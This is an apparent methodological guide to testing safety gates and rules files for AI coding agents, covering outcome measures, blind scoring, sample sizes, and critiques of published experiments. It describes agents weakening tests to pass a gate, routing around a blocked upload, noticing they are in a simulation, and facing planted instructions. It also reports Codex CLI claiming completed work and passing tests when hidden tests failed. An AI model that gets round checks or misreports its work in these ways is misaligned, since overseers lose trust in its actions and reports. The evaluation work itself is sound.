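They also measured how often the robot carried on unsafely, which is closer to an outcome. It did so in 100% of cases without monitoring and 22.2% with the full layer. But for a method with some safety checks built into each robot skill, the detection rate was 35.1% and the unsafe continuation rate was 64.9%. These add up to 100%, so for that method the second measure was just 100% minus the first. Collisions or dropped objects would have been better outcomes, because the simulator could have counted them without using the monitor's definition of a violation.

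### Compliance is not the outcome

Compliance with a rules file is a less circular measure, because an agent can break a written rule, but it is still a poor substitute for the outcome. ContextCov, which turns a rules file into automatic checks, raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%. That large rise doesn't show whether the resulting software had fewer faults.

Whether higher compliance improves outcomes depends on which rules the agent began to follow. A file might have nine rules about formatting and one about checking users' input for malicious text, which gives the agent 1,000 chances to comply over 100 sessions. With the tool, compliance with the formatting rules could rise from 600 of 900 chances to 813, while the agent followed the security rule in 70 sessions, the same as without the tool. Total compliance would rise from 67.0% to 88.3%, but the software would be no safer. Such a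 case is plausible because Cai and colleagues found that most rules concern workflow and formatting.

An agent can also do serious harm without breaking a rule. The sample policy in Gitpedia's copy of the toolkit's introduction denies actions of the types "drop", "delete" and "truncate", and allows almost everything else by default. An agent could replace every customer's address with a blank without violating this policy, but it would violate the policy if it tried to delete an empty temporary table.

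Compliance is still worth recording because it helps explain the outcome. If compliance rises but damage doesn't fall, the team probably has the wrong rules. If neither changes, the agent may be ignoring the file.

### Outcomes outside the tool's control

The best outcomes are ones that an observer can measure in the same way in every arm, without asking the tool or the agent.

| Outcome | How to measure it | What it can miss |
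|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Run tests that the agent could not read or change | Faults that nobody wrote a test for |
| Final state | Compare files, databases, branches and settings with what they should be | Data that the agent sent elsewhere |
| Outside request log | Record requests at the receiving service or on a separate machine | Damage inside the agent's own workspace |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | Have a person reproduce each suspected flaw | Flaws that nobody suspected |

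Hidden tests matter most when the tool itself uses tests. If a gate rejects any commit that fails the project's visible tests, every accepted commit passes them, and the pass rate is circular again. The agent might also satisfy the gate by weakening a test. Tests kept on another machine and run after the session ends avoid both problems.

Checking the final state requires deciding beforehand what should change. If the task is to correct one customer's address in a table of 500, the other 499 rows should be unchanged. A script can check this in a second, and the result doesn't depend on which command caused any damage, whether the gate had a rule about it, or how the agent described its work.

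A request log kept outside the gate records requests that the gate's own log misses. If the gate blocks an upload and the agent then writes a program to send the file, a log at the receiving server will show that the file arrived. The agent must not be able to edit or delete that log.

Safety and task success need separate scores. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), two government AI safety institutes, tested three agents on realistic tasks without an attacker. No agent was both fully correct and fully safe across all the scenarios. Agents that completed a task had often read information they didn't need or sent information to the wrong people. A single score for task completion would have hidden those failures.

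### Four sources of tasks

**Past incidents** are realistic tasks because they have already happened. But the team probably wrote its rules in response to them, and an incident may not recur when replayed. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replay of five past failures, three did not recur, with or without the fix.

**Planted hazards** give the agent a chance to do damage during a normal-looking task. In one scenario from *How Agents Fail*, the agent has to summarise all the settings in a project's configuration files, one of which contains secrets. A careful agent can leave the secrets out and still write a good summary. This matters because if the only way to finish were dangerous, even a perfect safeguard would appear to make the agent fail the task. The most common failure was partial redaction, so a scorer should search the summary for every secret and for fragments of each one.

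Planted hazards should be harmless even if the agent acts on them. HOL's *Canary Commons*, a shared collection of test cases, replaces real passwords with made-up markers and uses a reserved web address that doesn't belong to anyone.

**Ordinary work** shows the tool's drawbacks. The tasks should be a random sample or a consecutive run from the team's backlog, because people who pick tasks by hand tend to leave out the awkward ones. Some tasks should be long. Vaughan (2026) reports in *HANDBOOK.md and the Policy Compliance Gap* that agents gradually lose the details of rules as a session fills with other text, so a set of five-minute tasks could make a rules file look more effective than it is.

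**Cases the rule author never saw** show whether the tool works beyond the examples that inspired it. A team can use later incidents, other teams' incidents, or hazards planted by a colleague who hasn't read the rules. HOL's contributors do not choose whether a case goes into the public or held-out set, and its reviewers accept cases regardless of the results.

Researchers often don't choose tasks that are independent of the tool they are testing. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) proposes a four-layer safeguard and evaluates it on 1,081 samples from a benchmark built for the same paper. The benchmark is in Chinese, with a machine translation into English. The translation can show whether the safeguard works in a second language, but it adds no new hazards. A benchmark of that size can still help find gaps, and other people can reuse it, but it would be stronger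 evidence if someone else had written the cases.

Results for the four groups should stay separate. If a gate prevents 80% of the harm in past incidents and 20% in unseen cases, the average depends mostly on how many of each the team happened to include.

### Failures that are too rare or too common

A tool can't reduce a failure that never happens without it. Suppose one session in 1,000 loses data and a team runs 500 sessions in each arm. The arm without the tool has a 61% chance of losing no data ($0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$), in which case even a perfect tool would show no benefit. The team might conclude that the tool is useless or that its agents are safe, but neither conclusion would follow.

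Some failures have been much more common than that. Kozak, Zilouchian Moghaddam and Sivaraman (2025), in *When Developer Aid Becomes Security Debt*, ran five models on 93 real software setup tasks and found insecure actions in 21% of the runs. At that rate, about 42 of 200 sessions without a gate would include an insecure action, and a gate that halved the rate would reduce that to 21. An experiment has a good chance of detecting that difference.

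The 21% is a poor guess for a team planning an experiment today, though, because the models included GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are far behind current ones. Setting up software also involves more passwords, permissions and downloads than most programming does, and an insecure action, such as exposing a password, doesn't always lead to damage. A pilot of 50 to 100 sessions without the tool would give a better estimate for the team's own agent and tasks. If the team picks pilot tasks because they went wrong once, those tasks will probably go wrong less often in the main experiment.

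When failures are rare, evaluators usually plant hazards, which can make hazards too common in the test. In the robot study by Qin and colleagues, half of the trials contained an attempt at an unauthorised action and the rest contained an injected fault, so no trial was uneventful. In Microsoft's test, three quarters of the prompts were adversarial. Totals from such tests are a poor guide to how a tool performs in daily use.

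To carry a result over to daily work, the team needs the share of sessions that contain a hazard, $h$, and the share of those that end in harm without the tool ($r_0$) and with it ($r_1$):

$$\text{harm prevented per session} = h \times (r_0 - r_1)$$

Suppose a gate lowers the rate of harm in hazardous sessions from 40% to 10% and wrongly interrupts 3% of harmless sessions. In a test of 100 sessions, half of them hazardous, it prevents 15 harms and interrupts one or two harmless sessions. If only one session in 500 is hazardous in daily work, then over 10,000 sessions the gate prevents 6 harms and interrupts about 300 harmless sessions. It may still be worth using if each harm is a lost database, but that decision is much harder than it looked from the test results.

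Putting many hazards in one session can also change how the agent behaves. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI saw signs in some runs that the agent was treating the scenario as a simulation, and an agent that has just met three hazards could well become more careful about the next one. It helps to plant at most one hazard in a session and none in most sessions.

### Scoring without knowing the arm

Someone has to decide whether a deleted folder mattered or a suspected flaw is real. A scorer who knows that a session had the gate may judge it leniently, or look harder for faults if they dislike the gate. In blind scoring, the scorer judges each result without knowing which arm it came from.

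Someone other than the scorer gives each session a random number, shuffles the arms together and removes anything that reveals the tool, such as the gate's error messages. The scorer sees the request, the finished files and the state of any services, along with written criteria fixed in advance. Scoring the final state is better than scoring transcripts where possible, because an agent often mentions in the transcript that something blocked it. An easy check is to ask scorers afterwards to guess the arm. If they are right far more than half the time in a two-arm experiment, the scoring was not really blind.

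#### Static analysers

A static analyser looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it. It is attractive for counting vulnerabilities because it is quick and does not use information about which arm of the study produced the code. But many of its warnings are false alarms, and a governance tool can change the number of false alarms without changing the number of flaws.

Suppose an analyser gives 60 warnings in the arm without the tool and 40 in the arm with it. A person checks them all and confirms 12 real vulnerabilities in each arm. The entire drop was in false alarms, perhaps because the rules file required a coding style that the analyser flags less often. With some analysers, the agent can also suppress a warning by adding a comment to the line, without fixing the flaw.

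If the gate runs an analyser before each commit, counting that analyser's warnings afterwards is circular. The remedy is to use a different analyser and have a person confirm its warnings without knowing which arm the code came from. That person also reads a random sample of unflagged code from each arm to look for flaws the analyser missed.

#### AI models as judges

A language model can score thousands of sessions for less than a person would charge for a few dozen, but it has biases. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models' ratings of more than 5,000 answers with human experts' ratings. Some of the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, systematically gave higher scores to their own answers and to those of other models from the same family.

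Part of this preference can be justified, because a strong model's answers are often better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, to separate justified preference from bias. Much of the stronger models' preference for their own answers was correct. But a harmful bias remained when the judge's own answer was wrong, which is when an evaluator most needs an independent opinion. Both studies tested models that have since been replaced, so the size of the bias may have changed.

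If the same agent works in both arms, a judge that favours its own model family will tend to favour both arms, and much of the bias should cancel out. The bigger danger is when the governance tool is itself a model from the judge's family, because the two may miss the same harms. Suppose that 50 dangerous actions go ahead without an automated reviewer, and that the reviewer stops 40 of them and misses the other 10. If the judge also misses those 10, it will count 40 harms without the reviewer and none with it, when the true numbers are 50 and 10. The reviewer would then seem perfect, which is another form of circular measurement.

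AI judges also make errors unrelated to model family. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI wrote separate scoring criteria for each task and still found gaps in how their AI judges interpreted them. A sensible arrangement is to use a judge from a different company, show it the final state instead of the agent's report, and have people blindly score a random sample from each arm. If the judge misses 5% of harms in one arm and 25% in the other, a single overall accuracy figure will hide that difference.

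### Counting the costs

A tool's drawbacks are outcomes too, and the team should measure them in the same sessions as the benefits. Tool makers often report the drawback that is easiest to measure. Microsoft's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2026), a self-assessment of the toolkit, puts the full check of an action at about 0.1 milliseconds. It also acknowledges that the project has measured overhead in speed, not in terms such as reduced risk or prevented incidents. The computing time hardly matters, because a developer who spends three minutes sorting out a single false block loses as much time as about 1.7 million of these checks take.

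The rate of false blocks depends partly on settings. Microsoft's *Governing MCP tool calls in .NET with the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes a scanner that gives each tool a risk score out of 100, and suggests rejecting anything above 30 as an example. It advises users to adjust the threshold to the rate of false alarms they can accept. A team that does so should choose the threshold on one set of tasks and measure the error rates on another, because the threshold that works best on one set will look a little better on that set than on others.

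Counting four results (finished or unfinished, each with or without harm) shows lost task success, which is easy to overlook when a study focuses on safety. In the SABER experiment by Wu and colleagues, harm was about five percentage points lower with auto mode than without an approver, but the share of tasks left unfinished without harm was 41.2% with auto mode and 22.9% without an approver. The two arms used different software, which may explain part of both gaps.

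Cost is best measured per correctly completed task. If 100 sessions cost $100 without a tool and produce 80 correct results, each correct result costs $1.25. If the tool raises the bill to $110 and lowers the number of correct results to 70, the bill rises by 10% but the cost per correct result rises by 26%. The total should include model calls made by an automated reviewer, the agent's further attempts after a block, and the time people spend approving actions and investigating false blocks.

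Finally, developers may turn the tool off. Suppose that harm occurs in 4% of sessions without a gate and 1% of sessions with one, but developers turn the gate off in 30% of the sessions meant to have it. If those sessions are no riskier than the rest, harm will occur in 1.9% of all sessions meant to have the gate ($0.7 \times 1\% + 0.3 \times 4\%$). A team that left out the sessions where the gate was off would report 1%. The 1.9% is a better estimate of the harm rate after the team installs the gate. Measuring it requires a trial on live work, because a replay has no developers to turn the gate off.

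## How many runs are needed and how to analyse them

A fair comparison that measures the right outcome can still be too small to show whether the tool helps. Suppose an agent causes harm in 10% of sessions without a gate and 5% with it. If a team runs 20 sessions in each arm, it should expect about two harmful sessions without the gate and one with it. But in nearly four out of ten such experiments, the arm with the gate would have at least as many harmful sessions as the other by chance.

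The power of an experiment is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if that effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which means missing a real effect of that size one time in five. They usually count an effect as detected if the two-sided p-value is below 0.05, meaning that a tool with no effect would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, less than 5% of the time.

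### Runs needed to compare two failure rates

If $p_0$ is the failure rate without the tool, $p_1$ the rate with it and $\bar p$ the average of the two, the number of independent runs needed in each arm is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_0-p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.842 from the 80% power. For a fall from 10% to 5%, $\bar p$ is 0.075 and the formula gives

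$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.13875} + 0.842\sqrt{0.1375}\right)^2}{0.05^2} \approx 435$$

| Failure rate without the tool | With the tool | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 82 |
| 20% | 10% | 199 |
| 10% | 5% | 435 |
| 1% | 0.5% | about 4,670 |

The tool halves the failure rate in every row, but detecting that change takes far more runs when failures are rare. The last two rows both require about 65 to 70 failures across the two arms, and collecting that many takes roughly ten times as many runs when failures are a tenth as common. The formula also works for success rates. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, says that distinguishing a 60% success rate from 70% takes about 356 trials per arm, which matches the formula's result.

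With 100 runs per arm, an experiment would have only about a 27% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 10% to 5%. Any effect it did detect would probably look too large. If ten runs failed without the tool, as expected, the result would be significant only if three or fewer failed with the tool. The team would then report that the tool cut failures by at least 70%, when the true figure is 50%.

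Published tests can also have far too few trials. *CogArena* (2026), which puts AI agents through psychology experiments, acknowledges that one of its measures needs about fifty trials but has only six.

### What zero failures can show

If a tool's true failure rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is therefore

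$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs with no failures | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer once there are 30 or more.

The first question about a vendor's reported failure rate of "0.00%" is how many runs could have failed. Microsoft's test had 45 adversarial prompts. Its 15 valid prompts don't count because they didn't ask for anything forbidden. Even if the test's measure had not been circular, zero failures on 45 prompts would have been consistent with a true failure rate of up to 6.4%. Reporting two decimal places suggests that the rate is below 0.005%, which would take about 60,000 runs without a failure to support.

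The formula also assumes that the runs are a random sample of the situations the tool will face. Forty-five attacks written by one person are not such a sample, and a real attacker would look for an attack that isn't among them.

Having no failures with the tool shows a benefit only if enough runs fail without it. With 15 runs per arm and no failures with the tool, at least five runs without it must fail for an exact test to reach p < 0.05. An experiment of that size would therefore probably miss the benefit of even a perfect tool unless the agent failed more than about 30% of the time without it.

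### Running the same task in both arms

In a replay, the agent can attempt every task once with the tool and once without it. Comparing the two results for each task keeps differences in task difficulty from obscuring the tool's effect.

Suppose a team does this with 100 tasks. Twelve fail only without the tool, four fail only with it, and the other 84 end the same way in both arms. The tool has lowered the failure rate by eight percentage points. The 84 tasks say nothing about which arm is better, so the test uses only the other 16. If the tool made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to fail in either arm, like a coin toss. The probability of a split as uneven as 12 to 4, in either direction, is

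$$2 \times \frac{1+16+120+560+1820}{2^{16}} \approx 0.077$$

This result is fairly encouraging but not statistically significant by the usual standard. With the same proportions, 125 tasks would give a split of 15 to 5 and a p-value of 0.041.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend McNemar's test, which approximates this calculation. Their version includes a small correction and gives a p-value of 0.080 here, compared with 0.046 without the correction. A team that picked its test after seeing the results could therefore choose whether to call this result significant.

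Pairing helps most when many tasks fail in both arms. If 30 of the 84 tasks failed in both, the totals would be 42 failures without the tool and 34 with it. A test that ignored the pairing would give a p-value of about 0.3. To detect this difference with 80% power, a team would need about 194 tasks with pairing (388 runs), or about 577 runs per arm without it (1,154 in total).

The advice to pair comes from ordinary experimental statistics, and its current use in AI evaluation comes partly from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Miller, who works at Anthropic, calls the gain in precision "free" because it takes no extra runs.

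### Runs from the same repository

Sample-size formulas normally assume that each run is independent. Runs in one repository tend to turn out alike because they share code, tests and quirks, so each extra run there adds less information than a run somewhere new. Statisticians call this clustering. They measure the similarity with a correlation $r$, which is 0 if runs in the same repository are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they all end the same way. With $m$ runs per repository, the required number of runs grows by a factor called the design effect:

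$$1 + (m-1)r$$

With 20 runs per repository and a correlation of 0.2 between runs from the same repository, the required number of runs is multiplied by $1 + 19 \times 0.2 = 4.8$. Each arm then needs 2,088 runs instead of 435, from about 105 repositories. With only two runs per repository, the factor is 1.2, so each arm needs 522 runs, but they have to come from 261 repositories.

More runs can't fully make up for a shortage of repositories. If outcomes of runs in the same repository have a correlation of 0.2, an arm with 20 repositories can't provide more information than 100 independent runs ($20 / 0.2$), even with a thousand runs per repository.

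These figures apply when each repository is assigned to only one arm. Running both arms in every repository removes most of the problem, because a difficult repository then affects both arms equally. The remaining problem is that the tool may help more in some repositories than in others.

Clustering can make the margin of error much wider. Miller examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for questions that shared a passage made the margin of error 3.05 times as wide, so the test was about as informative as one with 1,000 independent questions.

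Treating related runs as independent can change a conclusion. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* tested the prediction that agents follow a rules file less closely as a task goes on. Between the first and third steps, code-checker warnings rose by 2.18 per 100 lines added. Treating each chain of steps as independent gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.11 to 4.93, which would have supported the prediction. Accounting for chains that shared a repository gave −0.08 to 4.96, which includes zero, so the result was inconclusive.

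That study used a clustered bootstrap, which a small team can run with a short script. The script draws repositories at random, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original sample. It then recalculates the tool's effect using all the runs from the repositories it drew. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. With only a handful of repositories, the interval tends to be too narrow.

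### Why repeating one task is no substitute for more tasks

A single run of each task can mislead because agents' results vary between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times per configuration, for a total of 60,000 runs. The best and worst success rates for the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, even though nothing changed between passes. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which should make its output predictable, did not remove the variation. The models were much weaker than current ones, so the amount of variation may differ today.

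Repeating tasks averages out this inconsistency, but it doesn't show how the tool would do on other tasks. Repeated runs of one task form a cluster, and their results are often strongly correlated. Mustahsan and colleagues measured correlations between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that require tools. For estimating performance across tasks, unlimited runs of one task would give as much information as about three independent runs if the correlation were 0.30, and about 1.3 if it were 0.77.

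In one example, task difficulty varies five times as much as an agent's results on the same task. With 400 runs in total, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each.

In a paired comparison, repeated runs can't remove the variation in how much the tool helps from task to task. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. By the same formula, unlimited answers would only reduce it to 6.6 points.

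Whether repeated runs are enough depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of tasks) from generalised accuracy (performance on all similar tasks). Repeated runs alone can give a precise estimate of benchmark accuracy. Estimates of generalised accuracy have wider error bars because they also depend on which tasks the researchers chose. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

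Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine passes through the 500-task benchmark, or 4,500 runs, per agent. That estimate applies to those tasks, not to software work in general. Similarly, a team that cares only about its own six repositories can treat them as fixed and avoid the added uncertainty from having so few, but it can't then claim that the tool works elsewhere.

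Keller and colleagues recommend a generalised linear mixed model, a regression that estimates each task's difficulty along with the agent's ability. It can give narrower error bars than simple averages, but it relies on more assumptions. For a small team, I expect the bootstrap to be easier to check.

### Showing that a cost is small

A team usually wants to show that its tool reduces harm without greatly reducing the useful work the agent does. A p-value above 0.05 is not enough to support the second claim, because a small experiment will often fail to detect a serious loss. For example, if the agent completes 45 of 50 tasks correctly both with and without the tool, the observed difference is zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 12 percentage points worse with the tool to 12 points better. This result doesn't rule out a serious loss.

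To show that a loss is small, a team sets a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss it would accept in return for the benefit. The tool passes if the whole confidence interval for the loss is below the margin. If the tool truly makes no difference and the agent completes 90% of tasks correctly, the team needs about 142 runs per arm for 80% power with a ten-point margin, 566 with a five-point margin and 3,530 with a two-point margin. Ruling out a small loss can take more runs than detecting a large benefit.

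The margin should depend on how much time the team loses to failures. If a gate is expected to save eight hours of repairs per 100 sessions and each lost task takes an hour to redo, losing eight more tasks per 100 sessions would cancel the benefit, so the margin should be well below eight percentage points.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* set five points as the largest acceptable drop in the share of hidden tests passed. With the rules file, the share fell by 7.7 points, with an interval of 2.6 to 13.4. The interval excludes zero, so there was probably some loss, but it includes five, so the study could not establish whether the loss was acceptable.

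Claiming that a tool makes no important difference in either direction requires the whole interval to fall inside a band around zero. Khatri makes this kind of claim in concluding that the way a rules file is supplied probably changes correctness by less than 10 to 15 points.

### Several outcomes and several models

A team that measures ten independent outcomes has a 40% chance ($1 - 0.95^{10}$) of getting at least one p-value below 0.05 even if the tool does nothing. The simplest protection is to name one primary outcome in advance and treat results on the others as hypotheses to test in later experiments.

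If several outcomes matter equally, Holm's method keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. With three outcomes, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the last below 0.05, and testing stops at the first failure. For p-values of 0.012, 0.03 and 0.20, only the first counts as significant, because 0.03 is above 0.025. Stricter thresholds require more runs. Dividing the 5% equally among five outcomes raises the number of runs needed per arm from 435 to 647.

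An average over several agents can also mislead. When *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* left out one of its four agents, Codex CLI, the 7.7-point loss shrank to 1.3 points, with an interval from a 3.9-point loss to a 0.6-point gain. That result would have passed the five-point margin. Teams should report each agent separately and repeat the analysis leaving out one agent at a time. Even if all four agents agree, four is a small sample for predicting the result for another. A team that uses only one agent should spend its runs on that agent.

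### What to write down before the first run

Preregistration means recording the plan before collecting results. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from a network of ten members including the US, the UK and the EU, calls preregistration best practice for AI evaluations and recommends using a power calculation to choose the number of test items. It formally excludes agents but says many of its practices apply to them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces draft guidance from January 2026 that covers agents.

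Evaluators should specify the primary outcome, the comparison and the smallest effect worth having in their hypotheses. They should also define in the plan which results would support the tool, count against it or be inconclusive.

Excluding runs can bias the comparison, because the tool can affect which runs are excluded. Suppose that 85 of 100 runs succeed without a gate, while with the gate 72 of 100 succeed, 8 fail and 20 time out after repeated blocks. Excluding the timeouts gives the gate a success rate of 90% (72 of 80), five points higher than without it. Across all 100 runs, the rate is 72%, which is 13 points lower. A safe rule is to exclude a run only for a fault unrelated to the arm it was in, such as a power cut, and to keep every other unfinished run in the total, recorded as unfinished.

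The stopping rule sets when data collection ends. If a team checks its results at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, a tool with no effect has about a 14% chance of appearing to work. The simplest rule is to fix the number of runs in advance and test once. Sequential tests allow early stopping without raising the error rate, and *Physical AI* cites one from robotics that needed up to 32% fewer trials.

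The team should also write the analysis code before it has any results. Running the code on made-up data exposes mistakes and forces the team to decide how to handle missing results and borderline scores. The team can then save the plan and code somewhere that records a reliable date, such as a public archive. Later changes are fine if the team reports and explains them.

### A protocol for a small team

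This protocol tests a gate by replay, using disposable copies of repositories and mock services.

1. **State the claim.** Name the agent, model and gate versions. The primary outcome is the share of hazard tasks that end in harm, and the expected benefit is a 15-point fall. The cost is the share of ordinary tasks completed correctly, with a non-inferiority margin of ten points.
2. **Collect the tasks.** Prepare 120 tasks with a planted hazard and 120 ordinary ones, from 24 repositories, with five of each kind per repository. A team with fewer repositories can spread the tasks evenly among them and limit its conclusion to those repositories.
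3. **Run a pilot.** Run 60 of the hazard tasks once without the gate. If fewer than nine end in harm, a 15-point fall is probably out of reach, so redesign the hazards or plan a larger experiment. Don't drop individual tasks because the agent handled them safely.
4. **Fix the plan.** Save the hypotheses, exclusions, scoring rules and analysis code with a date. Set the number of runs at 480 and don't test for an effect before they finish.
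5. **Run both arms.** Run every task once with the gate and once without it, in random order and from a fresh copy. Confirm at the start of each batch that the gate is on only where it should be.
6. **Score the results.** Use hidden tests and the final state of files and services. Have someone who doesn't know the arms check all unclear cases and 24 random results from each arm.
7. **Calculate two intervals.** Find the 95% confidence intervals for the fall in harm and the loss of completed tasks, resampling whole repositories. If the conclusion covers only those repositories, resample tasks within each one instead.
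8. **Apply the decision rule.** The gate passes if the harm interval is entirely above zero and the loss interval entirely below ten points. The result counts against it if the harm interval includes zero and stays below 15 points, or if the loss interval is entirely above ten. Anything else is inconclusive.

Detecting a fall in harm from 30% to 15% with 80% power takes 85 hazard tasks if a quarter of them end differently in the two arms, or 102 with a design effect of 1.2. By similar reasoning, the study needs about 95 ordinary tasks if a tenth of them end differently and the gate causes no real loss.

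The cost per run depends on the model and the length of the task. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replay cost about $0.12 per run, while figures in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* imply about $0.78 for a three-step task in Claude Code.

| Stage | Runs | At $0.12 per run | At $0.78 per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 60 | $7 | $47 |
| Hazard tasks, both arms | 240 | $29 | $187 |
| Ordinary tasks, both arms | 240 | $29 | $187 |
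| Total | 540 | $65 | $421 |

Staff time will probably cost much more than the runs. Preparing the 240 tasks would take 60 hours at 15 minutes each, though the team can reuse them to test later versions of the gate.

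## Three published comparisons examined

Three published experiments compared code that AI wrote with and without written rules. The first measured hidden tests and forbidden actions, the second counted scanner warnings, and the third measured completed tasks and cost.

### One rules file and four agents

Sandeep Dhuri, an independent researcher, built 20 small web applications for *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*. They handle payments, claims, scheduling and access control, and each has a three-step programming task. Before any run, he wrote tests from the task descriptions and stored them where the coding agents could not read them. Claude Code attempted all 20 tasks. Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model each attempted at least 12.

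The experiment had three arms. In one, the agent had no rules file. In another, it had a 278-word file of engineering rules, such as never using binary floating-point numbers for money and never writing passwords into source code. In the third, the placebo arm, it had a neutral 280-word file with no checkable rules. Dhuri switched off the agents' permission prompts to isolate the file's effect.

His main hypothesis was that the rules would reduce eight kinds of bugs, such as unsafe database queries. A similar page of rules had done so in his earlier study, in which models wrote code in a single turn. This time, automatic checkers flagged 11 lines of code in the arm without a file, 6 in the arm with the rules and 14 in the arm with the neutral file. Someone who compared only the first two arms could have reported that the rules cut bugs by 45%.

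Dhuri read all 31 without knowing which arm each came from, and judged every one a false alarm. Fourteen were ordinary comparisons of payment identifiers, which the checker seems to have misclassified as comparisons of amounts.

No arm had a confirmed bug, so the file could not lower the count. Rules might still prevent such bugs where agents make them, but these agents seldom or never did in applications of about 100 lines. By the zero-failure bound, 57 clean results without the file are compatible with bugs in up to about 5% of tasks, and the checkers may have missed some. A pilot would have revealed the lack of bugs, and harder tasks might have produced some. Dhuri had at least written beforehand that a low base rate would make his main hypothesis hard to confirm and impossible to refute.

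### The rule that Codex CLI read differently

The file did make a difference to the hidden tests, mostly for one agent:

| Hidden tests passed | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex CLI | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |
| All four | 98.2% | 90.9% | 97.0% |

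Codex CLI accounts for about 87% of the 7.7-point average loss mentioned earlier, which covers 56 matched pairs of runs. (The last row shows a gap of 7.3 points because one run without the file has no partner.)

The problem came from a rule about requests that a program might send twice. The rule requires the caller to attach a unique code, called an idempotency key, so that a repeated request takes effect only once. It gives payment calls as an example, but Codex CLI also applied it to other operations, such as issuing access keys. Dhuri's hidden tests never send an idempotency key, so they failed on code that required one.

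Codex CLI's behavior had some basis in the file's instructions, which were to implement exactly what each task required and nothing more, but also to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. Dhuri had not noticed that these instructions could conflict. A team that wanted idempotency keys everywhere would have counted Codex CLI's code as correct and the other three agents' code as a violation. The fall to 67.7% therefore measures departure from the task as Dhuri read it, and such a departure may not be a defect in another project.

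In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex CLI reported the task complete while its code failed more than half of the hidden tests. In one of these steps, it reported that all 17 tests passed, but its code passed only one of the three hidden tests. Its own tests had passed, presumably because it wrote them to match its reading of the rule. The 11 steps come from only four applications, and later steps in each application inherited the mistake made in the first, so they are closer to four independent observations than eleven.

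Codex CLI scored lower with the file in six of its 12 applications and the same in the other six. If the file made no difference, all six differences would go the same way by chance about 3% of the time, which is not significant after correcting for the four agents examined. But the added requirement appears in the agent's messages in all six cases, and the agent passed every hidden test with the neutral file, so the rule very likely caused the lower scores.

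Each agent attempted each task only once per arm in the main comparison, so it is unknown how often the result would recur. The result also comes from only one model. Dhuri had planned to test GPT-5.6 Sol but left out the setting that selects it, and he discovered from the agent's session files that Codex CLI had run GPT-6.1 Sol instead.

### The runs that the script left out

The second part of the experiment tested whether a rules file keeps an agent from doing things it should not do. Dhuri created four kinds of boundary in a harmless test environment. They involved a service that refused a request, a destructive shortcut, an instruction planted in material the agent had to read, and a recommendation to install an unnecessary package. Three agents faced each kind of boundary in five small projects, giving 15 runs per arm for each kind.

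At the first three boundaries, Dhuri also wanted to compare the file with a gate that blocked forbidden requests and logged them. His plan was to run the first two arms twice, but his script ran them once:

| Arm | Planned | What the script ran |
|---|---|---|
| No file | Without the gate and with it | Only with the gate |
| Rules file | Without the gate and with it | Only with the gate |
| Neutral file | Without the gate | Without the gate |

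The mistake made it impossible to tell whether the rules file reduced crossings. With the gate on, no forbidden request could succeed, so the arms with and without the file were both certain to have zero crossings. Comparing either arm with the neutral-file arm doesn't help, because that arm had no gate and any difference could come from the file, the gate or both.

The gate's log still records the agents' attempts, which occurred in 5 of 90 runs, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. All five runs used OpenCode with DeepSeek. The comparison is fair because the gate was on in both arms, but it is far too small. Detecting a drop in the rate of attempts from one run in 15 to one in 30 with 80% power would take about 670 runs per arm, and Dhuri had 45.

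In the neutral-file arm, the same kinds of request reached the mock service in 7 of 45 runs. This doesn't show that a neutral file makes agents less careful, because those runs had no gate and took place after the others. In the gated runs, the gate had also removed the planted instruction, at one boundary, from what some agents read.

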